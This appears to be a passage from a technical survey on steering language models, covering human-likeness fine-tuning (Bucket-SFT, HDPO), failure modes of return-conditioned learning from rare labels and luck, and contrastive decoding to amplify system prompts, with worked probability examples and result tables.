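The second stage, HDPO, is a form of DPO in which the human reply is preferred and the model's own reply is rejected. Another network, the critic, estimates how far a reply falls outside the usual human range for its bucket on features such as sentence length and punctuation. The loss also favours replies that the critic places closer to that range.

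The researchers tested four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The table gives the average MAUVE score, which measures how similar the pooled model and human replies are (higher is better), and people's ratings of the replies from 1 to 5.

| Method | MAUVE: English | MAUVE: Chinese | Rating: English | Rating: Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.67 | 0.58 | 3.75 | 3.70 |
| Ordinary SFT | 0.92 | 0.92 | 4.50 | 4.47 |
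| DPO | 0.82 | 0.54 | 3.30 | 3.18 |
| Bucket-SFT | 0.90 | 0.96 | 4.72 | 4.73 |
| HDPO | 0.79 | 0.79 | 4.81 | 4.79 |

Bucket-SFT matched the reference answers better than ordinary SFT in seven of the eight combinations of model and language. MAUVE, which measures the match in overall distribution, improved for every model in Chinese but got worse for every model in English. HDPO received the highest ratings but had a lower MAUVE score than Bucket-SFT in all eight combinations, so people can prefer replies whose overall distribution is less human. For two models in Chinese, HDPO's replies were also far from the human range in nearly every bucket, which Sai Teja and colleagues link to errors in the critic.

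The weighting can itself distort a distribution, because it depends on the length of the reply, which the model doesn't know beforehand. Suppose people give short answers to a question 90% of the time and long ones 10% of the time. In the English data, a long answer to a single question has 3.6 times the weight of a short one. The weighted loss is then lowest when the model gives long answers 29% of the time. A length label in the input would avoid this problem, because the model would learn a separate distribution for each length.

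The tests can't show whether this happened, because they used a temperature of 0.1, which makes a model give nearly the same reply to a given prompt each time. The measured variety comes mainly from different prompts.

### Labels that the training data don't cover

A trained label has a reliable meaning only where the training data contain enough examples of it. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show this for return labels. With unlimited data, the model's choices follow the same Bayesian rule as before:

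p(action | return) = p(action) × p(return | action) / p(return).

If no record has the requested return, p(return) is zero and the formula is undefined. The network still outputs an action, but it has to extrapolate from other returns.

Rare labels can require enormous datasets even when the task itself involves no chance. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a task with H steps in which the model chooses the better first action only if the user asks for a very high return. Fewer than one record in 10^(H/2) has such a return. For 20 steps, finding one takes about 10 billion records. Methods that learn the value of each step separately avoid this problem because they can combine good steps from different records.

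Networks sometimes generalise beyond the labels they have seen. Keskar and colleagues combined the code for a diet forum with codes for translation and got coherent text in both languages. But a large set of labels may not cover a new concept. To steer Mancelle from a one-sentence description, Castillo and colleagues first chose labels with similar descriptions. The result had a cosine similarity of only 0.03 to the labels that fit examples of the concept, where 1 is a perfect match. A correction trained on other concepts raised this to 0.41.

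### Outcome labels that select luck

An outcome label can fail even when the data cover it well. Suppose a person can take a sure payoff of 1 or a gamble with a 5% chance of 10 and a 95% chance of nothing. The records contain equal numbers of each choice. If the user asks for a return of 10, the model calculates

p(gamble | 10) = (0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0) = 1.

A model conditioned on a payoff of 10 gambles every time and earns 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 on average, half of what the sure option pays. More data wouldn't help, because everyone who received 10 had gambled. The label excludes the 95% of gamblers who received nothing.

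Gambling every time is correct if a researcher wants to reproduce the choices of past winners, but if the user wants a high payoff, the label is the wrong one to use. Labels for a text's source or offensiveness avoid this problem because they describe the text itself, but a label for the profit that followed a piece of investment advice would still have it.

Asking for a return of 1 solves this example, but sometimes no label works. In another case from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, with numbers filled in here, option A pays 1 with a probability of 95% and option B pays 1 with a probability of 5%. Otherwise, both pay nothing. People in the records chose A only 5% of the time. Asking for 1 gives

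p(A | 1) = (0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.5.

The evidence for A is strong, but the default against it is equally strong. The model scores 0.5 on average, although always choosing A would score 0.95.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) proposes labelling each record with the average return of similar behaviour. In the first example, every gamble gets the label 0.5, whether it won or lost, and every sure choice gets the label 1. Asking for the highest label then selects the sure choice.

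Deciding which records show similar behaviour is harder in longer tasks. The ESPER method trains one network to group the records and another to predict what the environment will do next. The first network is penalised if its groups improve the second network's predictions, because such groups would contain information about luck. The groups must also contain enough information to predict the person's or program's actions.

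| Task | Ordinary return label | Conservative Q-Learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gamble | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against a random-acting opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The best possible average is 1 on each task. ESPER corrects for luck, but it still needs records of the desired behaviour.

### Strengthening a prompt without training

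Most users can't retrain a model with labels. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, instead strengthen an ordinary system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. Their method is a form of contrastive decoding. At each token, it runs the model once with the target prompt and once with a default prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant." It then combines the two sets of token scores:

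new score = target score + α × (target score − default score).

An α of 0 leaves the target prompt's effect unchanged. Written with probabilities, the rule is

new probability ∝ p(target prompt) × [p(target prompt) / p(default prompt)]^α.

Suppose a model answers A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time with the default prompt, and 70% and 30% with the target prompt. With α = 1, the values before normalization are 0.7 × 0.7/0.9 = 0.544 for A and 0.3 × 0.3/0.1 = 0.9 for B, so the probability of B rises to 62%. With α = 2, it rises to 86%. In the Bayesian terms used earlier, the method raises the prompt's likelihood ratio to the power 1 + α.

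The experiments covered five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B. In the first two tasks, the model was prompted to act as a weak or strong maths student, and in the next two, to answer questions in one field only. The last column is the IFEval score.

| α | Weak student: correct | Strong student: correct | Off-topic questions refused | On-topic questions accepted | IFEval |
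|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.0% | 92.5% | 33.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% |
| 1 | 31.5% | 90.0% | 46.5% | 83.8% | 68.0% |
| 2 | 11.0% | 75.5% | 59.2% | 75.0% | 61.0% |

With an ordinary prompt, the student meant to be weak was almost as accurate as the strong one. Contrastive decoding widened this gap considerably, but at α = 2 it also made the strong student less accurate. On IFEval, α = 1 improved all five models by 1.1 to 8.5 points, while α = 2 left four of them below their original scores. Dong and colleagues recommend starting between 0.5 and 1 and using higher values when the request conflicts more strongly with the assistant's usual behaviour.

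A more specific contrast can reduce the side effects. With the default prompt, α = 2 raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of off-topic questions from 18% to 81% but lowered its acceptance of on-topic ones from 99% to 44%. With a prompt that described the unwanted behaviour (answering everything whatever the assigned role) and α = 3, Llama refused 63% of off-topic questions and still accepted 96% of on-topic ones. The same change lowered Qwen2.5-7B's refusals from 66% to 53%, so it doesn't help every model.

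The method takes about twice as much computation as ordinary decoding and needs access to the token scores, which many commercial services don't provide. It can also only amplify a difference that the prompt already makes, so if the target and default prompts give the same probabilities, no value of α will change them.

Choosing α is the greater difficulty in matching a distribution. In the example with A and B, an α of 0.93 would bring B to a target of 60%, but finding that value requires knowing the target. If another prompt had already moved B from 10% to the correct 60%, α = 1 would push it to 95%. The experiments used a temperature of zero, so they show that the method can change a model's most likely answer but don't test whether repeated samples match a target distribution.
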